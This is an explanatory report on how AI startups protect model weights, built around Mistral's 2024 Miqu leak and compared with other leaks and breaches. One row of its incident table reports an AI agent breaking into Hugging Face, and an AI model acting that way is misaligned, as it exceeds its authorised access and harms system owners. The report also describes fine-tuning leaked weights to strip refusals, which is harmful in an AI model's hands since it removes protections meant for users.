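# Model weight security at startups and the 2024 Miqu leak

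## Model weights and how startups share them with customers

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture (how a computer multiplies and adds those numbers) can run the model without its developer. Model weight security means keeping copies away from people the developer has not authorized. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral AI's customers posted a compressed version of an unreleased Mistral model online, where users came to call it Miqu. Mistral, a Paris startup, was less than a year old and had allowed the customer to have the file, so the case concerns how startups deliver their models as much as how they guard their own computers.

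### What someone with a copy can do

To train a model, a developer runs a large cluster of processors for weeks or months, and the output is a file. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, a 2024 interview, Gil described training in roughly those terms, and Mensch replied that it amounts to "zipping the world knowledge". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file takes only a network connection and some disk space.

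A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can change the model for every user at once. It can fix a flaw, block an abusive customer or withdraw the model altogether. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues are discussing models that developers publish on purpose, but the same applies to a leaked file.

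A commercial model has two kinds of safeguards. Filters and monitoring software on the developer's servers check its inputs and outputs, but these are not part of the weights, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. The model is also trained to refuse certain requests. A copy keeps this training, but whoever holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own choosing, until it stops refusing. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data resists such tampering about ten times as well as defences that developers add after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities from the model. A developer planning to publish a model can take that step in advance, but one that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to, and Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could come without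 any of these mitigations.

The harm from a leak depends on the model. If equally capable weights are already free to download, another set adds little to what a malicious user can do, although the developer still loses what it was selling. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the best models with published weights trailed the best private ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. For a startup whose models are somewhat behind the leaders, a leak may therefore be more of a commercial loss than a public danger. The public danger would become the greater concern if the startup's models came closer to the most capable systems.

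### Quantisation

Quantisation shrinks a model's file by storing each weight with fewer bits, the ones and zeros of computer memory, with some loss of quality. For example, a common 16-bit format has 65,536 possible patterns and can hold a weight of 0.731 to within 0.0001. Four bits allow only 16 patterns. If those 16 stand for values from −1 to 0.875 in steps of 0.125, the computer stores the weight as 0.75, the closest value, and the lost precision cannot be recovered. Practical schemes choose a separate step size for each small group of weights, which takes a little extra space.

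A model with 123 billion weights fills about 246 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 62 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding errors do less damage than one might expect. Prem AI's *How to Self-Host Mistral Large 3*, a guide from a company that sells AI deployment services, lists 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of one Mistral model. It rates the 4-bit version as equal to the 8-bit one on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens (word fragments), with some loss on longer inputs. This is a vendor's summary, not a controlled test, but it fits the common practice of running models in compressed form. A quantised copy matters for security because it is still a working model, but one that is easier to move and runs on cheaper hardware.

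### Open release, leak, theft and imitation

Outsiders can end up with a model, or something like it, in four ways that news coverage does not always keep apart.

In a deliberate open release, the developer publishes the weights itself. On 8 December 2023, Mistral posted a link to an 87-gigabyte download with no explanation, and three days later it published a description of the model, Mixtral 8x7B. Willison's *Mixtral of experts* records this sequence and the model's Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Mixtral is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. The developer of a closed-weight model intends to share the weights only with those it chooses, if anyone.

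A leak happens when someone who had been given access to the weights publishes them without permission. Miqu is the plain example.

Weight theft is the copying of model weights by someone without any right to access them. In October 2026 intruders used internal credentials of Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for other companies, to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal reported in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) that Fireworks later confirmed the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. In the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*, 林 (2026) specified that the intruders had accessed incomplete model weights, and added that Fireworks had at first detected no unauthorised access to customers' models. Because access does not prove copying, the case may not quite qualify as weight theft.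 As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft.

A rival can imitate a model without obtaining its weights. It might send a million questions to a chatbot, collect the answers and train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation. The resulting model behaves somewhat like the original but has different weights. To defend against this, the developer has to spot suspicious customers among the people using its service. Distillation falls outside weight security in the strict sense, which concerns leaks and theft.

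### Three ways to serve a client

A startup with a closed-weight model can sell it through its own hosted service, through a large cloud company's platform, or by self-deployment, in which customers run the model on their own machines or in their own cloud accounts. Mistral offered all three options by February 2024, when it launched its Large model and described them in *Au Large* (2024).

With a hosted service, the client never receives the weights. It sends text to an endpoint, the address of a particular model, and gets text back. The people who can access the weights are the developer's staff with server access and whoever controls the machines the developer rents. An intruder can get in through the second group. Claims Journal reported that in a separate incident on 24 October 2026, an intruder reached Fireworks through the outside cloud provider that hosts its machines. The client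 also has to send its prompts to the developer, and those may contain confidential documents.

On a cloud platform, a third company holds the model. Amazon's service for this, Bedrock, keeps each developer's models in a separate account inside Amazon's own network, and developers cannot access these accounts, according to *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. A contributor to AWS's question forum, in *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, quoted documentation that calls them escrow accounts, where the developer uploads its model and Amazon's service has permission to call it. Clients can use the model but do not get the file, and the developer does not see their prompts. The developer depends on Amazon to guard the weights, which for a startup may well mean better protection than it could build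 alone.

Startups also have commercial reasons to sell through cloud companies. Large companies put new software suppliers through lengthy purchasing and risk reviews, which can be shorter if the client already uses the cloud company. Mensch told Gil that about 1,000 customers arrived almost at once when Mistral Large went on sale through Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Self-deployment gives the client a copy of the weights. Mistral AI offered it "for the most sensitive use cases with access to our model weights", and Mensch told Gil that Mistral had customers "to whom we ship the weights" and who could then modify the model. A 2025 guide from the French cloud company OVHcloud, *Reference Architecture*, shows how to deploy a commercial Mistral model with 123 billion weights. The client buys a licence, collects a key from Mistral's website and runs a short program that downloads the weights into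 the client's own storage. It then starts the model on four Nvidia H100 processors, at 8 bits per weight. The licence key appears in the download command but not in the command that starts the model. After the download, the client's administrators, any colleagues or contractors they give access to, and the company that runs the storage can all access the file.

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, and none quite fits this arrangement. A licensed client can download the weights, as with an open-weight model, but the developer still relies on the weights staying secret. The list is only illustrative, but the omission suggests that the practice has received little attention.

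Clients ask for self-deployment mainly because they want to keep their data in-house. Banks were among the first. The trading arm of BNP Paribas began experimenting with Mistral's models in September 2023, and the bank signed a group-wide agreement the following July. BNP Paribas (2024) said Mistral's approach suited highly regulated institutions because it allowed controlled deployment on their own premises. Nothing in the announcement connects the bank with the Miqu leak. When the bank renewed the deal two years later, BNP Paribas (2026) gave the example of the identity checks that banks must run on customers, where data sensitivity and compliance demands are especially high. HSBC agreed in December 2025 to run Mistral's commercial models on its internal systems, and Mensch promised the bank "full ownership of data". The Spanish bank Abanca chose to build prototypes in the cloud and keep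 core banking code on its own premises, as VentureBeat reported in *Mistral AI's new coding assistant takes direct aim at GitHub Copilot*.

Governments also want independence from foreign suppliers. When the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, the company said its systems would run on France's own infrastructure, with "full control over critical data and technologies", according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

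These statements come mostly from the parties to a sale. They are good evidence of what clients want but weak evidence that self-deployment is safer, and they concern the safety of the client's data. Neither BNP Paribas nor HSBC explained in its announcements how it would protect Mistral's weights. The client's and developer's interests conflict, because a hosted service requires the client to trust the developer with its documents, while self-deployment requires the developer to trust the client with its main asset. Using a cloud platform requires both to trust a third company, which some banks and ministries are unwilling to do.

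Mistral continued to let customers host its closed models after the leak. Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, noted that clients could run the new closed-weight Medium 3 themselves on four or more processors. By May 2026 the company's general documentation, *Deployment*, listed only cloud platforms and Mistral's own computing service for commercial models, and kept local deployment for open-weight ones. However, a companion page, *Self-Deployment*, invited enterprises to get in touch about a self-hosted version of its software. Releasing a model openly also avoids the risk of a leak, because clients then hold no secret weights. Prem AI pointed out that Mistral Large 2 required a commercial licence for self-deployment, whereas Large 3 carries the Apache licence.

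### Mistral in late 2023

Timothée Lacroix, Guillaume Lample and Arthur Mensch founded Mistral in mid-2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta, whose Llama models had shown how much outside developers wanted weights they could download. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, that September after about four months' work. Mensch told Gil that the company began with no processors and trained the model on about 500, and that its staff worked in squads of five and had few holidays. He said the team was lean and had worked mostly on production.

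The Decoder's *Mistral AI raises 415 million and launches API service* covered Mistral's $415 million funding round that December and the hosted service the company opened on the 11th. Two of the service's three chat endpoints ran models that anyone could download. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) described the model behind the third, mistral-medium, as a prototype under test. It scored highest of the three on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Willison noted at the time that Mistral claimed mistral-medium could compete with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

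Mensch called this strategy "open core". Mistral gave away good models to win over developers and charged for better ones, starting with financial firms because they were the most ready to buy. The very young company wanted everyone to copy the free models' weights, but its income depended on the paid models' weights, which some customers expected to receive as files.

Experts who propose security measures for frontier weights have a different sort of organisation in mind than a startup. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable states. Bengio and colleagues expect closing the industry's present gaps to take heavy spending on hardware, software, staff and buildings, in some cases over several years, and they doubt that private companies can manage it all alone. It is unclear whether a company of Mistral's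 size in late 2023 could have met such a standard on its own premises, or for copies held on a customer's premises.

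## The Miqu leak of January 2024

### From upload to confirmation

On 26 January 2024 an account named miqudev uploaded a 25.5-gigabyte file to *miqu-1-70b*, a new repository (a public folder for a model's files and description) on Hugging Face. Two larger versions of the same model followed. Press accounts date the upload slightly later. VentureBeat reported that "Miqu Dev" posted the files on or about 28 January, and that an anonymous user shared a link that day on 4chan, a message board with an active community of people who run language models on their own computers. Hugging Face logs uploads automatically, so its date of 26 January for the first file is more reliable. The file was probably public for two days before many people noticed.

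The uploader disclosed little. On the original Hugging Face description page, *miqu 70b*, miqudev announced the "first model in the potential series", gave its prompt format as Mistral's, and told users not to change one setting because the model had already been trained to handle inputs of 32,000 tokens. No series followed, and in May 2025 miqudev's repository still held only this model.

Users first looked at the model's prompt format, which was labeled as Mistral's. A chat model is trained with certain markers around each instruction and gives worse answers without them. But the label proved little about the model's origin, because anyone who fine-tunes a model can choose any format, and Mistral's closely resembles the one Meta used for its Llama 2 chat models.

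The architecture was more informative, though it pointed to Meta. The model had 80 layers (successive stages of calculation) and about 69 billion weights, the same as the largest Llama 2 model, and Mistral had published no model with those dimensions. Anyone with enough processors could have built it by training Meta's published weights further. But Llama 2 accepted only about 4,000 tokens of input, and extending that to the leaked model's 32,000 takes a lot of training, so a lone hobbyist was a less likely source.

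Some users then compared Miqu's answers with those of mistral-medium, the closed-weight model on Mistral's paid service. They found the answers similar, though Miqu seemed weaker on harder tasks. The comparison could not by itself establish a leak, because two models that one company had trained on much the same data would behave this way, and so would an imitation distilled from mistral-medium's answers.

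People also speculated about the name. Second State (2024), which makes software for running models, suggested that "mi" stood for Mistral and "qu" for quantised. VentureBeat quoted Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondering the same thing. Some users suspected that Mistral was behind the leak, since it had released earlier models as downloads without explanation. Others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

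### Mensch's account

On 31 January, five days after the first upload, Mensch posted an explanation on X. He said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained this model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could start work quickly with its first customers. It finished the pretraining, the long first phase of training, on the day it released Mistral 7B.

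By that account, the model was about four months old when it leaked. Mistral had made it by further training weights that Meta had already released, so part of what the file contained was already public.

Most of the other details in circulation were guesses. Mensch did not name the customer or say whether the employee was miqudev. He also did not say whether either had posted the 4chan link, although VentureBeat thought miqudev might have done so. He did not say who had quantised the model. Mistral may have delivered it already quantised, or the employee may have received 16-bit weights and quantised them before uploading. Mensch also did not explain how he knew where the copy came from. A watermark could have identified the customer if each customer's copy carried a different one, but the customer may equally well have admitted the leak.

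Mensch also never said that Miqu was mistral-medium. Second State reported that many people took his post as a subtle confirmation, and it used the name freely in its own instructions for running the model. The dates are compatible, since the leaked model had finished pretraining more than two months before Mistral opened mistral-medium to paying users in December 2023. But Mensch added that Mistral had "made good progress since", and mistral-medium could have been part of that progress. It is safer to call Miqu an early relative of mistral-medium, and possibly an early version of it.

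Mensch's post oddly describes the old model as "distributed quite openly". VentureBeat's quotation follows the phrase with an ellipsis, which suggests that he went on to qualify it, but Second State's copy of the post has a full stop there, so he did not. He almost certainly did not mean that the public could download the model, because he called its publication a leak. He might have meant that many people could use it through the hosted service, but that would not explain how a customer's employee had the weights, because a hosted service sends out only answers.

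The word "openly" probably refers more to how loosely Mistral controlled the copies it gave early customers than to how many it gave out, since Mensch wrote of "a few selected customers" in the next sentence. Mensch also had a motive for this wording, since a leak looks less embarrassing if the model was never much of a secret. The terms under which the customer received the file would show how open the distribution was, but neither company has published them.

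### An hour's upload

The employee needed very little time or equipment. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, or about 48 gigabytes when compressed to about 5.5 bits per weight. At an upload speed of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) a second, the compressed file takes a little over an hour to send and the 16-bit file takes more than three hours.

The files that miqudev posted closely match this arithmetic. The table uses the more exact count of 69 billion weights. Its first row is calculated because nobody has published Mistral's own 16-bit file.

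| Version | Size | Bits per weight | Upload at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (calculated) | 138 GB | 16 | 3 hours 4 minutes |
| "5-bit" | 48.8 GB | 5.7 | 65 minutes |
| "4-bit" | 41.4 GB | 4.8 | 55 minutes |
| "2-bit" | 25.5 GB | 3.0 | 34 minutes |

Each version uses more bits than its label suggests because the format also stores step sizes and keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision.

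The largest of the three files, at 49 gigabytes, would have taken about six and a half minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection, and it fits on a cheap memory stick. A company that monitors its network for large outgoing transfers might notice one that size. But if the file left from the customer's network, only the customer could have noticed, and the customer had less to lose than Mistral did.

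The smallest file, a 2-bit version less than a fifth of the original size, was evidently good enough to use. Second State asked it a trick question: someone has five apples today and ate three last week, so how many are there now? It answered correctly, as did Mixtral, while Mistral 7B got it wrong, though a single riddle is not a measure of quality. The company also ran the leaked model on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer designed for robots and other devices.

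### How good the model was

Much of the excitement came from a single result on EQ-Bench, a test in which a model reads a dialogue and rates the characters' emotions. On 30 January, the X user N8 Programs reported that Miqu had scored 83.5 (quoted in TechBriefly, 2024), which put it ahead of mistral-medium and every other model except GPT-4. In a post that Second State reproduced, another user reported that Miqu scored just below mistral-medium on MT-Bench and about 61% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Early testers mostly found it as good as Mixtral or better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

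The fullest first-hand results are in *miqu-1-70b-sf*, by 152334H, a pseudonymous developer who converted the leaked model back to a 16-bit format. 152334H measured 74.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and 70.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Hugging Face's public leaderboard later listed 75.5% on MMLU and 67.7% on GSM8K.

OpenAI had reported 86.4% on MMLU for GPT-4, some 11 or 12 points above Miqu's score. N8 Programs had pointed out that EQ-Bench scores usually track MMLU scores, with a correlation of 0.97, but Miqu was an exception, and its EQ-Bench result made it look closer to GPT-4 than it was. VentureBeat's report on 31 January nevertheless raised the prospect of a free model in GPT-4's class. Slashdot's headline, *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance*, also wrongly described the model as new and open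 source. One Slashdot commenter who had tried it thought it a "middle of the road" model for its size that refused too many requests.

The rebuilt model did less well on a later, harder version of the Hugging Face leaderboard. It solved 10.8% of the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set and scored 35.9 on MMLU-Pro, a more difficult successor to MMLU, on a scale where guessing earns zero.

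A model like Miqu is obsolete by 2026 standards, and anyone can download much stronger ones. By May 2026, Mistral had published on Hugging Face the weights of *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*, a model from the product line that Miqu closely resembled. In January 2024, the loss was mainly commercial, because the free file performed almost as well as a model that Mistral was charging for. That loss was probably short-lived, because Mistral launched its stronger Large model the following month.

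### No takedown

Mensch's other public response was a joke suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". According to the repository's history, he made it by proposing an edit to the description page from his own account, though VentureBeat and The Decoder described it as a comment on the Hugging Face post. The uploader, miqudev, accepted the edit, which made Mensch a listed contributor to the leaked copy. The edit lengthened the page from 491 bytes to about 8,500, and the discussion beneath it ran to 106 comments.

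The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to have the files removed. Mistral may have asked privately, but all three files were still available in May 2025.

Some users wanted the leaked files taken down. In *Ethical issue(s)* on Hugging Face, one proposed removing the model unless the uploader explained its origin, out of respect for Mistral and because tolerating a leak might discourage other companies from publishing models. Most replies were hostile. One user warned Hugging Face's staff to contact Mistral before acting, since Mistral did not seem to mind. Others promised to spread the file by torrent, and one wrote, "if he takes it down ill re-upload it myself". A week after Mensch's post, BarraHome, in *Ethical issue(s)*, made a similar complaint about the rebuilt version, calling it stolen, and closed the complaint the same day. If Mensch's account is right, "stolen" was inaccurate,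 because Mistral had given the model to the employee's company.

The uploader does not seem to have rushed to disappear. On 4 February, miqudev approved modster's change *Add miku.mp4 to the readme*, which added a video to the description page. Someone expecting a lawsuit might have been more cautious, but the person behind the account may not have been the employee Mensch blamed.

VentureBeat and The Decoder did not name the customer or the employee, and neither reported legal action. Nobody appears to have publicly identified them since, and no later report of a lawsuit has emerged. Companies often settle such matters in private, so the employee may still have lost the job or Mistral the customer.

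### The rebuilt version and its descendants

Meanwhile, other developers were turning the leaked files into new models. The format miqudev used is convenient for running a model but awkward for changing it, because common training tools expect 16-bit weights. The *miqu-1-70b-sf* page from Featherless AI, a model-hosting company, dates a rebuilt 16-bit version to 30 January, the day before Mensch confirmed the leak.

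152334H made the 16-bit version by converting each code in the 5-bit file to the number it stands for and saving that number in 16 bits. This did not restore the detail lost in quantisation. As a check, 152334H gave both versions the same request for florid prose, and their answers matched for the first 22 words. For outsiders who wanted to modify the model, quantisation had therefore caused a delay of about four days from the first upload.

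People began fine-tuning the model almost at once. Featherless AI's *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) describes a quick experimental training run dated 31 January. Another fine-tuned version, *Senku 70B Full GGUF* on Hugging Face, reached 84.9 on EQ-Bench, slightly higher than the leaked model scored.

Others merged the model, which means combining existing weights without new training. One method stacks layers. For *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, the developer wolfram took three overlapping 40-layer blocks from the rebuilt Miqu (the first half, the middle and the second half) and stacked them into a 120-layer model. *miquliz 120b GGUF*, on Hugging Face, alternates blocks from Miqu with blocks from a different model. Another method averages the corresponding weights of two models. Featherless AI's *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2024) describes a merge of this type from March 2024, built for "uncensored roleplaying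 and storytelling".

That last model illustrates how the safeguards in a leaked model can erode. The Slashdot commenter had complained that Miqu's "refusal dial" was turned up to 11, so Mistral had evidently trained the model to decline some requests. Within seven weeks, a descendant was being promoted for not declining them. Neither the commenter's impression nor the host's description is a test of how often each model refuses, but it is clear enough that the descendant refuses less.

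The page for the rebuilt model eventually listed 102 derivatives: 25 fine-tuned versions, 50 merges, 13 adapters (small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour) and 14 requantised copies. The true number is probably higher, because the list includes only published work whose developers declared what they started from.

Lack of permission did little to stop people from reusing the leaked weights. 152334H added a licence that forbade merging and named mergekit, a popular merging tool. Merges still appeared on the list, and wolfram made one with mergekit. 152334H also had no obvious right to license Mistral's weights. On the page for the 103-billion-weight model, wolfram credited Mistral with the original, joked that nobody should use leaked weights, and then argued seriously that weights produced by a machine have no copyright owner. The page was still online in August 2026, although only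 28 people or programs had downloaded the model in the preceding month.

### Accepted risk or failed control

Mistral's reaction suggests that it had accepted the risk of a leak. Mensch said the company had distributed the model "quite openly", and a developer that watermarks a copy has already considered that it might leak. The model was four months old and was built on weights that Meta had published, and Mistral was about to launch a better one. The publicity may even have been welcome to a young company that gave away some of its models to attract developers. The leak did not stop Mistral from offering self-deployment, which Willison found was still available for the closed-weight Medium 3.

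There is also a good case that Mistral's controls failed. The company was selling access to mistral-medium and had not chosen to compete with a free file of similar quality. It had restricted early access to selected customers, which would make little sense if it did not care who had the weights. The watermark may have helped trace the leak, but it did not deter the employee. A relaxed public response would have been sensible whatever Mensch felt in private, because thousands of people might already have had the file, some were promising to repost it, and a legal threat would have antagonised the developers Mistral was courting.

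The evidence slightly favours accepted risk, at least for this model. Nearly all of it is what Mensch did and wrote after the leak, when he had good reason to play it down. Mistral's contract with the customer, a list of who received copies, or an internal rule on which models could leave the company would be far better evidence, but none of these is public.

Mistral chose to give customers a usable file and rely on contracts, goodwill and the fear of being caught to protect it. These did not stop one customer's employee from leaking it. Stronger protection for Mistral's own servers would not have prevented the leak, because the employee did not need to break into them.

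A single case cannot show how often such leaks happen. The number of customers who held copies is unknown, as is the number of people at each who could reach the file. If there were five such customers, one leak would be statistically compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. Even that range is misleading, because people study Mistral's early customers after one of them leaked and ignore startups whose customers kept their copies safe. This selection makes leaks look more common than they are. Undetected leaks have the opposite effect. Miqu became famous because someone posted it on a public website and it turned out to be good. If an employee had quietly passed the file to a competitor, outsiders would probably never have heard of it.

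The case is also a poor guide to how Mistral guarded its newest weights. A company may be careless with an old model it has already given to customers but strict with one it is about to sell. Mensch's account of the leak gives no information about who inside Mistral could have copied the weights of Mistral Large that January, or what would have stopped them.

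## Other leaks and break-ins at AI developers

Other model weights had reached the public without their developer's permission before Miqu, and Mistral has had at least one more security failure since. The table compares the Miqu leak with eight other incidents from 2022 to 2026. Company sizes are rough because reliable headcounts for the startups are scarce.

| Date | Company and size | Route | Did weights get out? | Response |
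|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stability AI, startup | Someone posted Stable Diffusion on 4chan before its release | Yes | Released the model anyway |
| October 2022 | Anlatan (NovelAI), small startup | Break-in to code stores | Yes | Copyright notices |
| March 2023 | Meta, tens of thousands of staff | Copies offered to researchers | Yes | Takedown requests |
| January 2024 | Mistral, startup under a year old | A customer's employee (Miqu) | Yes | Confirmed the leak, no known takedown |
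| April 2026 | Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers | A contractor's access to Mythos | No sign of it | Investigation |
| May 2026 | Mistral, three-year-old startup | Poisoned outside software | No evidence of it | Removed its own poisoned packages, warned users |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers | The same poisoned software | No evidence of it | Hired investigators, replaced credentials |
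| July 2026 | Hugging Face, model host | An AI agent's break-in | None reported | Rebuilt machines, told law enforcement |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI, startup that runs other companies' models | Misused internal credentials | Intruders reached incomplete weights, copying unconfirmed | Notified customers |

### Copies for researchers

Meta's first LLaMA models leaked in much the same way as Miqu. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered them to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations who requested access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to all the models on 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The four models had 118 billion weights in total, or about 236 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but users quickly copied them to GitHub and Hugging Face. CyberScoop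 reported that someone asked Meta to add the download link to its own GitHub page.

Meta reacted more firmly than Mistral later did. It filed takedown requests, and a spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", as Boughedda reported for Investing.com. That remark leaves it slightly unclear whether an approved researcher posted the files, which would make this a leak like Miqu, or an outsider obtained them under false pretences, which would be closer to weight theft. Nobody appears to have publicly identified the person responsible.

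In a letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), two US senators criticized Meta for letting researchers download LLaMA instead of keeping it under central control, as its competitors did with their models. ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* quotes them as writing that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They also suspected that Meta did not mind, because its chief AI scientist had called open models commercially important. Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download that July, which fits their suspicion. The same criticism applies to Mistral, though less strongly, because Mistral gave copies to a few selected customers, while Meta had invited applications from researchers in general.

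In 2022, Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the startup Stability AI, reportedly appeared on 4chan before its release date. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry covering the leak and the pornographic deepfakes of celebrities that users made with the model. Stability AI was about to release the weights publicly, so it lost little more than control over the timing. Users would probably have made the deepfakes after the official release anyway.

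### The NovelAI break-in

The NovelAI case is different because its developer, Anlatan, had not given the weights to anyone. Anlatan is a small American company that owns NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating images. It launched the service's image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, someone broke into Anlatan's GitHub account and other code repositories, and the company's software and model files were soon circulating online.

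On 12 November, five weeks after the break-in, Anlatan made a copyright complaint to Google about a notebook (a web page that runs code) that was distributing "leaked checkpoint" files for NovelAI, which contain saved weights. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Japanese post on Hugging Face, reproduces the complaint. Its uploader suspected that Anything v3.0, a free image model, also infringed copyright.

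Anlatan called the files "leaked", but by this report's definitions this was weight theft, because the intruder had no right to be in the company's systems. It is the clearest case in the table of a startup losing weights because it failed to protect its own computers. Better security at Anlatan might have prevented the loss, whereas better security at Mistral could not have prevented the Miqu leak.

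### Outsiders using Anthropic's Mythos

Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a preview of it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could fix their own software before a wider release. A handful of people in a private Discord chat started using it on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

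One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and so already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train their models. They were still using Mythos when Bloomberg's report appeared later that month, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* adds that the group found and tested unreleased models as a hobby, and that they had not broken into Anthropic's own infrastructure. Davies (2026) called the users hackers in a Euronews report, but they seem to have relied mostly on the access one member had through work.

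Nobody reported that the users had copied Mythos's weights, although Fortune's headline said they had "leaked" the model. They could only use it remotely, so Anthropic could in principle cut off their access, which Mistral could not do with Miqu. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a comparable lapse a year earlier, when it accidentally exposed internal models (Krebs on Security, 2025).

The Mythos case is still relevant to startups that ship weights. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to the hosted model, and that an unauthorised user "was bound to happen". If Anthropic had shipped the weights instead, far fewer employees would have needed direct access to the files, but any one of them could have caused an irreversible leak.

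### The TanStack attack reaches Mistral

In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP attacked Mistral through third-party software, a method known as a supply-chain attack. Programmers build software from thousands of free packages that other people maintain, and their computers often download updates automatically. A criminal who adds malicious code to a popular package can therefore reach everyone who installs it.

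TeamPCP hid malicious code in one package, collected the passwords and access keys of developers who installed it, and used those to poison packages the victims maintained, which let it repeat the process. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) explains that a worm, a program that spreads by itself, did part of this work. The attackers called it Mini Shai-Hulud, after the sandworms in the novel *Dune*.

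On 11 May the group compromised TanStack, a collection of free tools for building websites that is downloaded more than 177 million times a week. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, the group released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and the wider campaign hit more than 170 packages that day. The updates looked genuine because they went out through the projects' normal publishing systems.

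The worm reached at least one Mistral developer's computer. Poisoned versions of Mistral's client software, which customers' programmers use to connect to its models, appeared that night. Mistral AI's customer advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), lists nine versions for JavaScript and one for Python. The JavaScript versions were online for about three hours, as was the Python version.

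The JavaScript versions were harmless because they depended on a file that did not exist. But as soon as a customer's software loaded the Python version on a Linux computer, it started a hidden program that searched for credentials. Mistral told anyone who had installed the Python version to clean the machine and replace every password and key accessible from it. If a client kept a self-deployed model on that machine, or a key to the place where the model was stored, the thieves might have been able to reach Mistral's weights without entering Mistral's systems, though no such case is publicly known.

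Mistral published the advisory on 12 May, declared the problem under control the next day and closed its investigation on 14 May. It found one affected developer device and "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure".

### The repositories for sale

Within days of the attack, an account using TeamPCP's name offered Mistral's internal code for sale on a hacking forum. The seller claimed to have about 450 repositories, totalling roughly 5 gigabytes, and asked for $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that the price was negotiable, and that the seller would sell to only one buyer and had invited Mistral to buy the files. The seller threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week.

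The offer came with little proof. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no downloadable samples, only a list of 24 archive names. Some suggested software for running or fine-tuning models, such as *mistral-inference-internal*. Others looked like work for clients, such as *pfizer-rfp-2025* (an RFP is a request for bids). The names are plausible for a company like Mistral, but a forger could have made them up.

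Mistral told the press more than it put in its advisory, which mentioned only the developer's computer and the poisoned packages. According to TechRadar, it told BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a "codebase management system", but that the affected data was not part of its core code repositories. It added that its hosted services, the user data it managed and its research and testing environments were safe. Mistral thus conceded that the attackers had reached some code, but did not confirm the seller's figures. Apostol's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* noted at the time that the company had not verified the alleged theft in its advisory, whose list of updates ends on 14 May.

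Both accounts can be true. Many companies rent their code-management system from a firm such as GitHub, so Mistral may not have counted that system as part of its "global infrastructure". The advisory was also meant only to help customers find out whether they had installed a poisoned package, but a customer who read nothing else would not have learned that attackers had reached Mistral's code.

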